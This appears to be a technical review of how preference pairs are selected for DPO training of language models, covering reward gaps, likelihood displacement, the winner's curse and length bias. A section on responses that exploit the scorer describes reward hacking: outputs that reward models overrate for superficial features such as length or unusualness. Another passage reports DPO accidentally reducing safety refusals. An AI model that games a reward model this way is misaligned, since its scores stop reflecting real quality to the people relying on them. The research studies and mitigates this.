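The paper defines β as the inverse of the usual coefficient, but the formula here uses the usual one. With 80% win rates, fully on-policy sampling and α = 0.5, the policy oscillates for any β below 0.2. If the preferences have a consistent order instead, the policy tends to concentrate on the top response. With α = 1 and at least some sampling from a fixed source, it eventually puts all its probability on that response.

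The supporting experiments are simulations with four responses per prompt and did not involve training a language model. Chen and colleagues built 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered sets of preferences from human ratings. They created the cycles by comparing different pairs on different qualities, such as one pair on correctness and another on verbosity, so the experiments don't show how common cycles are among real evaluators. Concentration seems the more relevant danger when pairs are picked by a single reward score, because such a score can't produce a cycle.

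### When the policy can't represent the right ranking

Pair counts can affect what DPO learns even when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards among those the policy can express, weighting each pair by its count. The counts don't matter if the policy can express the true rewards, but it usually can't, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

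Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single weight θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^(−θ) and 1, so the policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is better, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of all. With β = 2 and only these comparisons, the optimum is θ = 0.5, where the first response has a probability of 51%, the best one falls to 19%, and the average reward drops to 1.88. If all the comparisons are instead between the first two responses, θ becomes −0.25, the best response rises to 42%, and the average reward increases to 2.09. In both cases every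 label is statistically correct and the data are unlimited, so the results differ only because the developer chose different pairs to compare.

The starting policy in this example gives each response a probability of a third, so poor coverage by the policy can't explain the failure. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage of this kind isn't sufficient for DPO to succeed. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data. These numbers account for reward differences that the policy can't express, and a penalty limits how much they account for differences that the policy could learn.

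In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The test didn't measure how many rankings DPO had reversed, so AuxDPO's large gain is only indirect evidence that the three-response problem occurs in language models. The general theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, but developers often use a β of 0.1 or less.

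### Responses that never appear in the data

Reweighting the pairs doesn't help if the good responses are missing from the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the DPO loss is the same for any two policies whose probabilities for the responses in the data differ only by a common factor. Halving the probability of every response in the dataset and moving the freed probability to nonsense would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

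They also derive how one gradient step changes the probability of a response that does appear in the data. The probability rises if the response wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and falls if it wins less often. An absent response has no win rate, so in this analysis its probability doesn't change. A developer whose pool contains only mediocre biographies therefore can't expect DPO to produce an excellent one, however good the selection rule is.

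The claim about absent responses is too strong for real models. Because responses share parameters, training can change the probability of an absent response, but only through its resemblance to responses in the data. In the toy model, A and D both change a lot even though neither appears in the pair (B, F). Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. After one training step on a single pair, the probability of an absent response that resembled the winner rose noticeably, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed.

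To test the value of better candidates, Kim and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the winners with the model's own samples that a reward model rated highest, then trained again. This version beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. They then drew new winners from the improved model and trained it further, which raised the win rate against ordinary DPO to 58.6%. The second round included extra training as well as better winners, so the winners may not account for all of the improvement.

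### The winner usually matters more than the loser

Pan and colleagues go a step further and ask which side of the pair deserves the better data. Let π_w(*y*) be how often a response appears as a winner and π_l(*y*) how often it appears as a loser. If the developer draws winners and losers independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

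This result doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences. If a response is twice as common among winners as among losers, DPO doubles its probability relative to the reference policy when β = 1 and quadruples it when β = 0.5, before rescaling. If β = 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, π_l and π_ref cancel and the policy reproduces the distribution of winners. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the winners limits how good the policy can get. The losers matter less, because two sets of losers that differ only in responses that rarely win produce similar policies.

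Selecting responses from a pool violates the independence assumption, especially if the rule chooses the loser based on the winner. A response that wins but never loses also has an infinite ratio. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why winners might matter more than losers than for calculating the result of a particular rule.

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of them. In one series of experiments, they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser. In the other, they kept the worst response as the loser and varied the winner. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

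| Prompts from | Response that varied | Poorest | Second | Third | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Loser (worst to high) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Winner (low to best) | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Loser (worst to high) | 20.9 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Winner (low to best) | 15.2 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.9 |

Improving the winner added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2, while changing the loser changed the score by at most 2.9 and 1.7 points. In another comparison, the score rose by 8.7 points when the winners improved and the gap between winner and loser stayed about the same. It rose by 1.4 points when the winners stayed identical and only the gap widened, from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale.

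The choice of loser still matters. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval score rose every time the loser got worse, but the source of the losers made a larger difference than their grade. Mixing in on-policy losers as 10% of the data raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two points. An overall quality grade can also hide important differences. In the biography example, F and E are both plausible losers, but they push A's probability in opposite directions.

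The loser has almost no effect on the average gradient when the winners are fixed, each loser is a fresh random sample from the current policy, and β is small. The gradient for a pair pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with the same weight, which is close to one half for every pair when β is small. The average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is always zero, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others. The loser's term therefore averages out, and the remaining update is close to supervised fine-tuning on the winners, with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference.

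To check this, Pan and colleagues trained one model with this form of DPO and another with fine-tuning alone. The AlpacaEval scores were 19.0 and 18.7 on Open Assistant 2, and 37.6 and 35.8 on UltraFeedback. The second gap is large enough to suggest that the equivalence is only approximate.

The argument holds only if losers are chosen at random, but most selection rules choose losers because they are unusual. In the toy model, pairing B with a random loser from the pool would give an average difference vector of about (2.2, −2.5) instead of (6, −3). A's probability would hardly change at first, and the average number of false claims would fall. So in this example, the policy becomes less accurate because the loser is F, the answer with the least support that the rule allows.

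### When the winner's own probability falls

In the cases so far, DPO makes the winning response more likely, but it can also make both responses less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Several groups had noticed this before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) named it and traced it to pairs whose two responses are too similar.

Their simplest experiment trained a model on one prompt, which contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one word. When the winner was "No" and the loser was "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

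A language model stores a vector for each word it can output, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. The update again pushes the model towards the difference vector, which here is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Most of the shared negative meaning cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated word, or even one with the opposite meaning.

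The same thing can happen with the biographies. Suppose a rule counts only false claims and picks E, which has six, over A, which has eight. The difference vector is (−4, −2), which penalises true claims as well as false ones. E scores −44, below the pool average of about −34, so it loses probability even though it won. The answers that gain probability are C and the two with the fewest true claims, D and F.

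For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

*H_w* is the sum of the model's internal vectors for each token of the winner, and *H_l* is the same sum for the loser. A high score means that the winner overlaps more with the loser than with itself, so lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. The raw score also depends on length. High-scoring pairs often had a loser longer than the winner, because a longer loser adds more terms to the first part of the formula.

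Razin and colleagues sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the winners' probabilities fell. Edit distance didn't predict displacement. Rules such as *DCRM*'s look for pairs with few edits between them, but two texts can differ in a few words and still be far apart inside the model. These rules therefore don't necessarily select pairs that cause displacement, but they don't screen them out either.

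Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make models refuse unsafe prompts more often, but the models refused less often. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose the preferred response in those pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

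Selecting pairs more strictly was the most effective remedy. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the winner's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Most of the pairs the filter removed contained either two refusals or two compliant answers. A support-maximising rule with a large minimum gap might remove many of the same pairs, provided the score clearly separates refusals from compliance.

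Later work also changed the loss. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the reference gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, β is 1, and the training target is a 10/11 probability that the winner is preferred. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes the winner 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.002 and 0.0001, which are both far below their reference values.

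C-3DPO adds a second equation. One version requires the sum of the two log-probabilities to equal its value under the reference. In the example, this leaves a single solution, with the winner's probability at about 0.063 and the loser's at about 0.003. In practice, a penalty enforces the condition approximately. Asadi and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

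These constraints keep the winner's probability from falling, but they apply only to the two responses in the pair. In the biography example, B's probability rises and F's falls even without a constraint, but the probability of A, which isn't in the dataset, nearly doubles. Lowering A's probability would require a pair in which A is the loser, or a loser for B that shares more of A's faults.

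## Selecting for the most support

Best-versus-worst pairing, the usual support-maximising rule, is popular mainly because it is easy to use, needing only one score per response and no side-by-side comparisons. The wide score gap between the two responses also makes the label more reliable, since under the Bradley-Terry model the weaker response wins less often as the gap grows.

For LLM-jp's new models, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) paired the best and worst of four responses, but only if their scores met two thresholds. For helpfulness, the best response had to score above 6 out of 10 and lead the worst by at least 2. For safety, it had to score above 3 out of 5 and lead by at least 1. The minimum top score excludes prompts where all four responses are poor, which makes sense because Pan and colleagues found that the winner's quality matters most in DPO. If several responses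 tied for last place, up to two of them became losers, so one prompt could supply two pairs.

A rule that requires a gap can produce too few pairs when the model does well. One mathematics dataset gave the smaller model 5,000 pairs each at low and medium reasoning effort, but only 874 at high effort. Longer reasoning may have made the four answers equally good more often, but it may also have pushed more responses over the 64,000-token limit. The evaluation compares the finished models with other models, so it doesn't show how much the pairing rule contributed.

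### The pair (A, D)

In the pool of six biographies, best-versus-worst pairing selects A, with 12 true claims and 8 false ones, over D, with 2 true claims and no false ones. The difference vector is (10, 8), so in the log-linear model the update adds ten points to an answer's score for each true claim and eight for each false one. The last column below assumes that all six answers start equally likely and that training continues until θ = (0.3, 0.24), which gives true claims the same weight as in the (B, F) example.

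| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 184 | 74% |
| E | 8 | 6 | 128 | 14% |
| B | 9 | 1 | 98 | 6% |
| C | 7 | 2 | 86 | 4% |
| F | 3 | 4 | 62 | 2% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 20 | under 1% |

The policy's answers now average 10.9 true claims, up from 6.8, which was the rule's aim. But they also average 7.0 false claims, up from 3.5, so the share of claims that are true falls from 66% to 61%. The policy now almost never gives D, the only answer without an error. The checker made no mistakes. The policy learned to make more false claims because the winner had more claims of both kinds and the rule counted only the true ones.

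### What happens as the pool grows

Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt did not steadily improve any of the four models they tested, even though the best response in a larger pool is probably better. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and trained on the best and worst with DPO. As the pool grew, the Llama base model's scores fluctuated, and both instruction-tuned models eventually got worse.

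Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 23.75% before DPO. DPO raised this to 31.86% with two responses per prompt, 45.23% with five and 46.88% with 20. The win rate fell to 42.98% with 60 responses and 42.01% with 400.

Xiao and colleagues then varied both members of the pair. They sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's rewards. They kept the responses with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Pairing these seven responses, with the higher reward as the winner, gives 21 kinds of pair. They built a dataset from each kind and trained all four models on each one, which produced 84 policies.

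No policy did worse than the model it started from. A winner at μ + 2σ and a loser at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases, and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a score of 48.18. Pairs with a small gap did much worse. Pairing the same winner with a loser at μ + σ gave a score of only 34.63.

They repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows length-corrected win rates.

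| Loser's position | Winner with the highest reward | Winner at μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

Moving the loser from the lowest reward to μ − 2σ added 7 points with one winner and 11 with the other. Raising the loser's reward further mattered less. With the highest-reward winner, using an average response as the loser still gave a score within a point of the best result. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance can move a score by a point or two, and I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences.

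Xiao and colleagues gained seven points from a small change in the loser. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about nine of 400 responses lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the new loser was roughly the ninth worst response instead of the worst.

Their final method keeps the best of all *n* responses as the winner but takes the loser from a random sample of five. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed rewards it averages about μ − 1.2σ. Scores rose for all four models as *n* went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Scores also rose and then levelled off with a second reward model, Skywork. The trained Llama model did no worse on four academic benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

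The practical benefit is fairly modest for the number of responses needed. In their best-known comparison, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1 on AlpacaEval and 37.3 on Arena-Hard with 400 responses per prompt. In earlier published work, ordinary DPO scored 48.2 and 35.2 on the same model with only five. The gain on AlpacaEval looks larger against Xiao and colleagues' own five-response result of 45.23.

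### Why the worst response makes a poor loser

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting to outliers. For large *n*, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of *n* normally distributed rewards is approximately

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

They put this gap into the logistic function in the DPO loss and argue that the loss flattens as the gap grows, leaving the policy little to learn. But the loss flattens only when the policy strongly favours the winner, whatever the reward scores, so the argument also assumes that the policy can easily tell apart pairs with a large reward gap. The training curves partly support this assumption, because the best-versus-worst pairs reached the lowest loss.

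The reward gap still seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. With 400 responses, the highest and lowest rewards are about 5.9σ apart on average. Moving the loser to μ − 2σ reduces the gap only to about 5.0σ, which is more than twice the average gap between the best and worst of five responses. If large gaps were the main problem, this pairing should do worse than best-versus-worst with five responses, but it does better.

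The lowest-scoring response may be a poor choice of losing response for another reason. The worst of 400 random samples could easily be a failure such as endless repetition or an answer in the wrong language. The policy rarely produces such responses, so learning to avoid them would do little to improve its ordinary answers. Reading a sample of the rejected responses would be a simple way to check for such failures.

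This would also explain why Pan and colleagues got their best UltraFeedback results when the loser was the worst of five responses, which is usually an ordinary weak answer. LLM-jp's pool of four is even smaller, so Xiao and colleagues' results give little reason to think its losers were too extreme.

### Overestimating the winner

The highest score in a pool tends to be too high, because a response can come first by being good or by getting a lucky score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose that the true quality of the responses has standard deviation *s*, and that the scorer adds random errors with standard deviation *e*. If both are normally distributed, the top scorer's expected lead over the average response is

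$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_N\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

Here κ_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of one point, the results are:

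| Responses in the pool | Measured lead | True lead | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Conversely, the loser is usually better than its score suggests. In the pool of sixteen, the winner appears to lead the loser by 5 points, but its true lead is 2.5.

Requiring a minimum gap between the winning and losing scores gives only limited protection against noise in the judge's scores. Suppose four answers are equally good and a judge's scores vary by one point around the correct value. The highest and lowest scores will differ by about two points on average, so a threshold of two would admit many pairs with no real difference in quality.

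Hu and Tang measured the same statistical effect in selecting instructions rather than responses. In their experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

It also weakens one piece of evidence in Xiao and colleagues' paper. They report that the average reward of the three highest-scoring responses rises with pool size, and take this as a sign of higher quality. But the average would rise even if all the responses were equally good and their scores differed only by chance.

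Random error of this kind doesn't make a larger pool harmful. In the table, the best of sixteen is still better than the best of four, though by less than the scores suggest. A larger pool can produce a worse winner only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

### Responses that exploit the scorer

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how this can happen. Best-of-*N* sampling generates *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the same rule used to pick the winner in best-versus-worst pairing. The paper treats the choice as a competition between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. In large pools, an incorrect response can get the highest score if incorrect responses' scores vary more, even when their average is lower.

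For example, suppose half of all responses are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Correct responses score higher on average, but 94% of the responses that score above 4 are incorrect. Only about one response in 83 scores that high, so a pool of five will contain at least one about 6% of the time, but a pool of 200 will about 91% of the time.

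In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found this kind of decline in practice. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual responses, which the reward model scores highly for superficial reasons because its training data contained little like them.

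They didn't train a policy on the selected answers, and Xiao and colleagues found no comparable decline when only the winner's pool grew. ArmoRM may have been harder to exploit. The benchmarks also differ: GSM8K checks answers against a key, while AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge. If that judge and the reward model both give high scores to the same superficial features, AlpacaEval results won't show the problem.

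Length is the best-known feature of this kind. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares training on GPT-4o's preferences with training on preferences set by a simpler rule, based on the size of the model that wrote each response. The policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o's likely bias towards long answers.

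Selection can strengthen such a bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) examines which pairs different strategies pick from three existing datasets. Two strategies strongly favoured pairs whose winner was much longer than the loser. Training on those pairs would expose a policy to a stronger link between length and winning than the full datasets contain.

### Length filters, less extreme pairs and combined scores

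LLM-jp's length filter would remove the pair (A, D) and leave the prompt unused, because A makes ten times as many claims as D. A joint search that included the length limit would return (B, F), which has the largest support gap among the pairs of similar length. The limit would then improve accuracy as well as control length, but only because the longest answer in this pool also has the most errors.

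LLM-jp's filter compares only the final answers, but the DPO loss covers the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer. The policy could therefore still learn to prefer longer or shorter reasoning.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token the model generated. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show the correction had worked.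 Filtering pairs is different from penalizing the reward, but developers who filter pairs should probably still check confidence and accuracy as well as length.

Another option is to choose less extreme responses. Xiao and colleagues do this for the loser, but their method needs a large pool. With only six biographies, the answer closest to two standard deviations below the mean is still D. For the winner, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-*n*, which draws a response at random but favours higher scorers, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly. If each biography's chance were proportional to *e*^(*s*/3), where *s* is its number of true claims, A would win about 52% of the time and B about 19%. This would reduce the policy's exposure to A's errors but would sometimes pick a weak answer as the winner.

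Developers can also combine several scores. In the earlier example, averaging two scorers with independent errors would raise the true lead of the best of sixteen from 1.25 to 1.45 points. Averaging wouldn't reduce errors that both scorers share, such as a preference for long answers.

Yu and colleagues instead combine the reward with a penalty for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts unusual responses poorly, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. With 512 answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BBH-Hard. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer raised accuracy on BBH-Hard further, to 22.1%, which suggests that the reward model made selection worse there.

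A developer would need to change this penalty before using it to select pairs. Subtracting it from every score makes unusual responses less likely to win but more likely to lose, so the loser could become even more extreme. Adding the penalty instead when choosing the loser would avoid this.

Any of these combinations could still choose A over D. Two fact-checkers that both count true claims perfectly would select that pair, because neither score includes the false claims.

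## How far apart the winner and loser should be

Pairing the best response with the worst gives each prompt the widest gap its pool of responses allows. Papers give conflicting advice on whether wide gaps help, partly because they measure the gap in two ways and use it for two decisions.

A developer can use the gap between responses to choose which two to pair for each prompt. In the pool of six biographies, they could pair B with F, for a gap of six true claims, or with C, for a gap of two. They can also use the gap to choose which pairs to keep. With 60,000 pairs, one per prompt, they might train only on the 6,000 with the widest gaps. LLM-jp did both, pairing the best and worst responses in each pool and then dropping prompts whose gap was too small. Dropping pairs also changes the mix of prompts. If the policy answers some prompts equally well every time, their pairs will have small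 gaps and a filter for wide gaps will remove them.

### External and implicit gaps

The external reward gap is the difference between the scores that a reward model or judge gives to the two responses. The implicit reward gap is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss:

$$g_{\mathrm{ext}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad g_{\mathrm{imp}} = \beta\,[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]$$

The external gap estimates how much better the winner is than the loser. The implicit gap measures how far DPO has moved a model towards the winner and away from the loser, and it is negative if the model has moved the other way. The implicit gap is zero for every pair before training, so sorting pairs by it requires a model that has already been through DPO, which is often not the model the developer plans to train.

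Papers often call a pair with a small gap "hard" or "difficult", which is different from calling a prompt hard. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* recommends training on the hardest prompts, but it studies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and measures a prompt's difficulty by testing the model on it several times.

### The argument for wide gaps

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) argues that errors in the labels make a model learn weaker preferences than it should, an effect it calls parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true reward gap is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the better response wins 73% of the time. If an error shifts the gap up or down by 2, with equal probability, before each comparison, the better response wins only 61% of the time, and a model fitted to those labels infers a gap of 0.45.

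The same error matters less when the gap is wide. With a true gap of 4, it lowers the better response's win rate only from 98% to 94%. Choosing pairs by their measured gap also favours those in which the error happened to help the winner, so the measured gap tends to overestimate the true one, which is the winner's curse again. Deng and colleagues expect this overestimate to offset the shrinkage, but the two errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

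Their selection method, BeeS, uses both gaps. They train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs to get the implicit gap, and use the Skywork reward model for the external one. They convert each gap into a probability that the label is correct, and combine the two probabilities as if they were independent evidence:

$$p = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair needs a high score from both sources to rank near the top.

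The main experiments trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates. In the lower two rows, the pairs were already the best and worst of five responses sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so only the choice of which pairs to keep varied.

| Model trained | Source of pairs | Random 10% | Widest external gaps | Widest implicit gaps | BeeS | All pairs |
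|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Instruct | UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Base | Best and worst of five | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Instruct | Best and worst of five | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

Training on the subset selected by BeeS beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. With other models, the gain ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8 for Mistral-7B. Some of the gain may come from better winners rather than wider gaps, because a response that is far ahead of the loser is often a good one. Pan and colleagues held the winner fixed and found only a small benefit from widening the gap.

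Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit gaps. Its win rate on the original AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 83% after training on random pairs. The training loss fell just as quickly on these pairs as on those with large positive gaps, so the model learned the wrong preferences easily. A rule that uses the absolute size of the implicit gap would treat pairs with large negative and large positive gaps alike.

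### The argument for small implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−*g*_imp), which is 0.5 when the implicit gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3, so a pair that the model already separates well contributes little to training. They therefore keep only the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps.

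The argument has a weakness, because Qi and colleagues measured the gap with one model and trained another. They sorted the pairs with a Llama-3 model that had been through several rounds of DPO, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For Tulu 3, every pair started with an implicit gap of zero and a weight of one half. A small gap in the sorting model could still predict which pairs will be hard for Tulu 3 to learn, but the formula doesn't show that it will.

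The gains were mostly small. On four datasets, the selected pairs beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval. They also beat the full dataset on seven of eight win rates, counting both corrected and raw. A difference this small could be luck on any one dataset, but a lead over random selection on all four is less likely to be.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs, with mixed results. They claim better results than with the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their table shows this for only 11 of 20 scores (55%). With one dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

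A bigger problem is that Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so the most negative come first, even though they call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of their gradient argument. If a tenth or more of a dataset has negative gaps, all the selected pairs will be negative. Deng and colleagues found pairs like these extremely harmful. The two experiments used different sorting models, and Deng and colleagues selected a more extreme 3% of UltraFeedback, but neither difference clearly explains why such pairs would help in one experiment and do so much damage in the other.

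### Three rules, three different pairs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two gaps answer different questions. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the implicit gap equals the true reward gap. The external gap is therefore an estimate of where training should end, and the implicit gap shows where the model is now. Huang and colleagues select pairs by the difference, which they call alignment potential:

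$$M_{AP} = |g_{\mathrm{ext}}| - |g_{\mathrm{imp}}|$$

The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. Subtracting signed gaps would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and put the mislabelled pair near the top of the ranking. With absolute values, the pair scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

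The rules can give completely different results. Suppose three pairs have the same external gap, and BeeS treats a gap of 5 as certainly correct and a gap of −5 as certainly wrong.

| External gap | Implicit gap | BeeS probability | Qi and colleagues' order | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | **0.99** | Last | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | Middle | **4** |
| 4 | −4 | 0.50 | **First** | 0 |

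BeeS selects pairs on which both scores agree, but the policy may have little left to learn from them. Alignment potential selects pairs the model can't yet separate, and Qi and colleagues' rule selects pairs where the model and the label conflict. Huang and colleagues report that the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential trained both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B better than the top 40% by either gap alone. This supports using both gaps, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with BeeS, which also uses both.

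### Separating difficulty from wrong labels

Pairs with small external gaps are harder to tell apart, and an imperfect scorer is also more likely to pick the wrong winner in them. An experiment that removes these pairs therefore can't show which property caused the harm. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, ICLR 2026) address this by assuming access to an oracle reward model, which gives the true rewards, so they can vary the gap without also varying the number of wrong labels.

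Wibisono and colleagues found that pairs with wider gaps trained better models, particularly when the base model was small. The result held for DPO, GRPO and reward-model training, and when they added noise to the rewards. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only reason that pairs with small gaps train worse models. But even when an oracle supplies the rewards, pairs with wider gaps can still have better winners, so the benefit attributed to the gap may come from the winner's quality.

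Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion with a different measure. They define a pair's difficulty by its validation loss and argue that very difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity to learn. Leaving out the difficult pairs improved all four models they tested, on two datasets. Sorting the easy pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference. Difficult pairs did more harm on the version of UltraFeedback they used, which is known to contain mislabelled examples, so wrong labels probably account for part of the effect.

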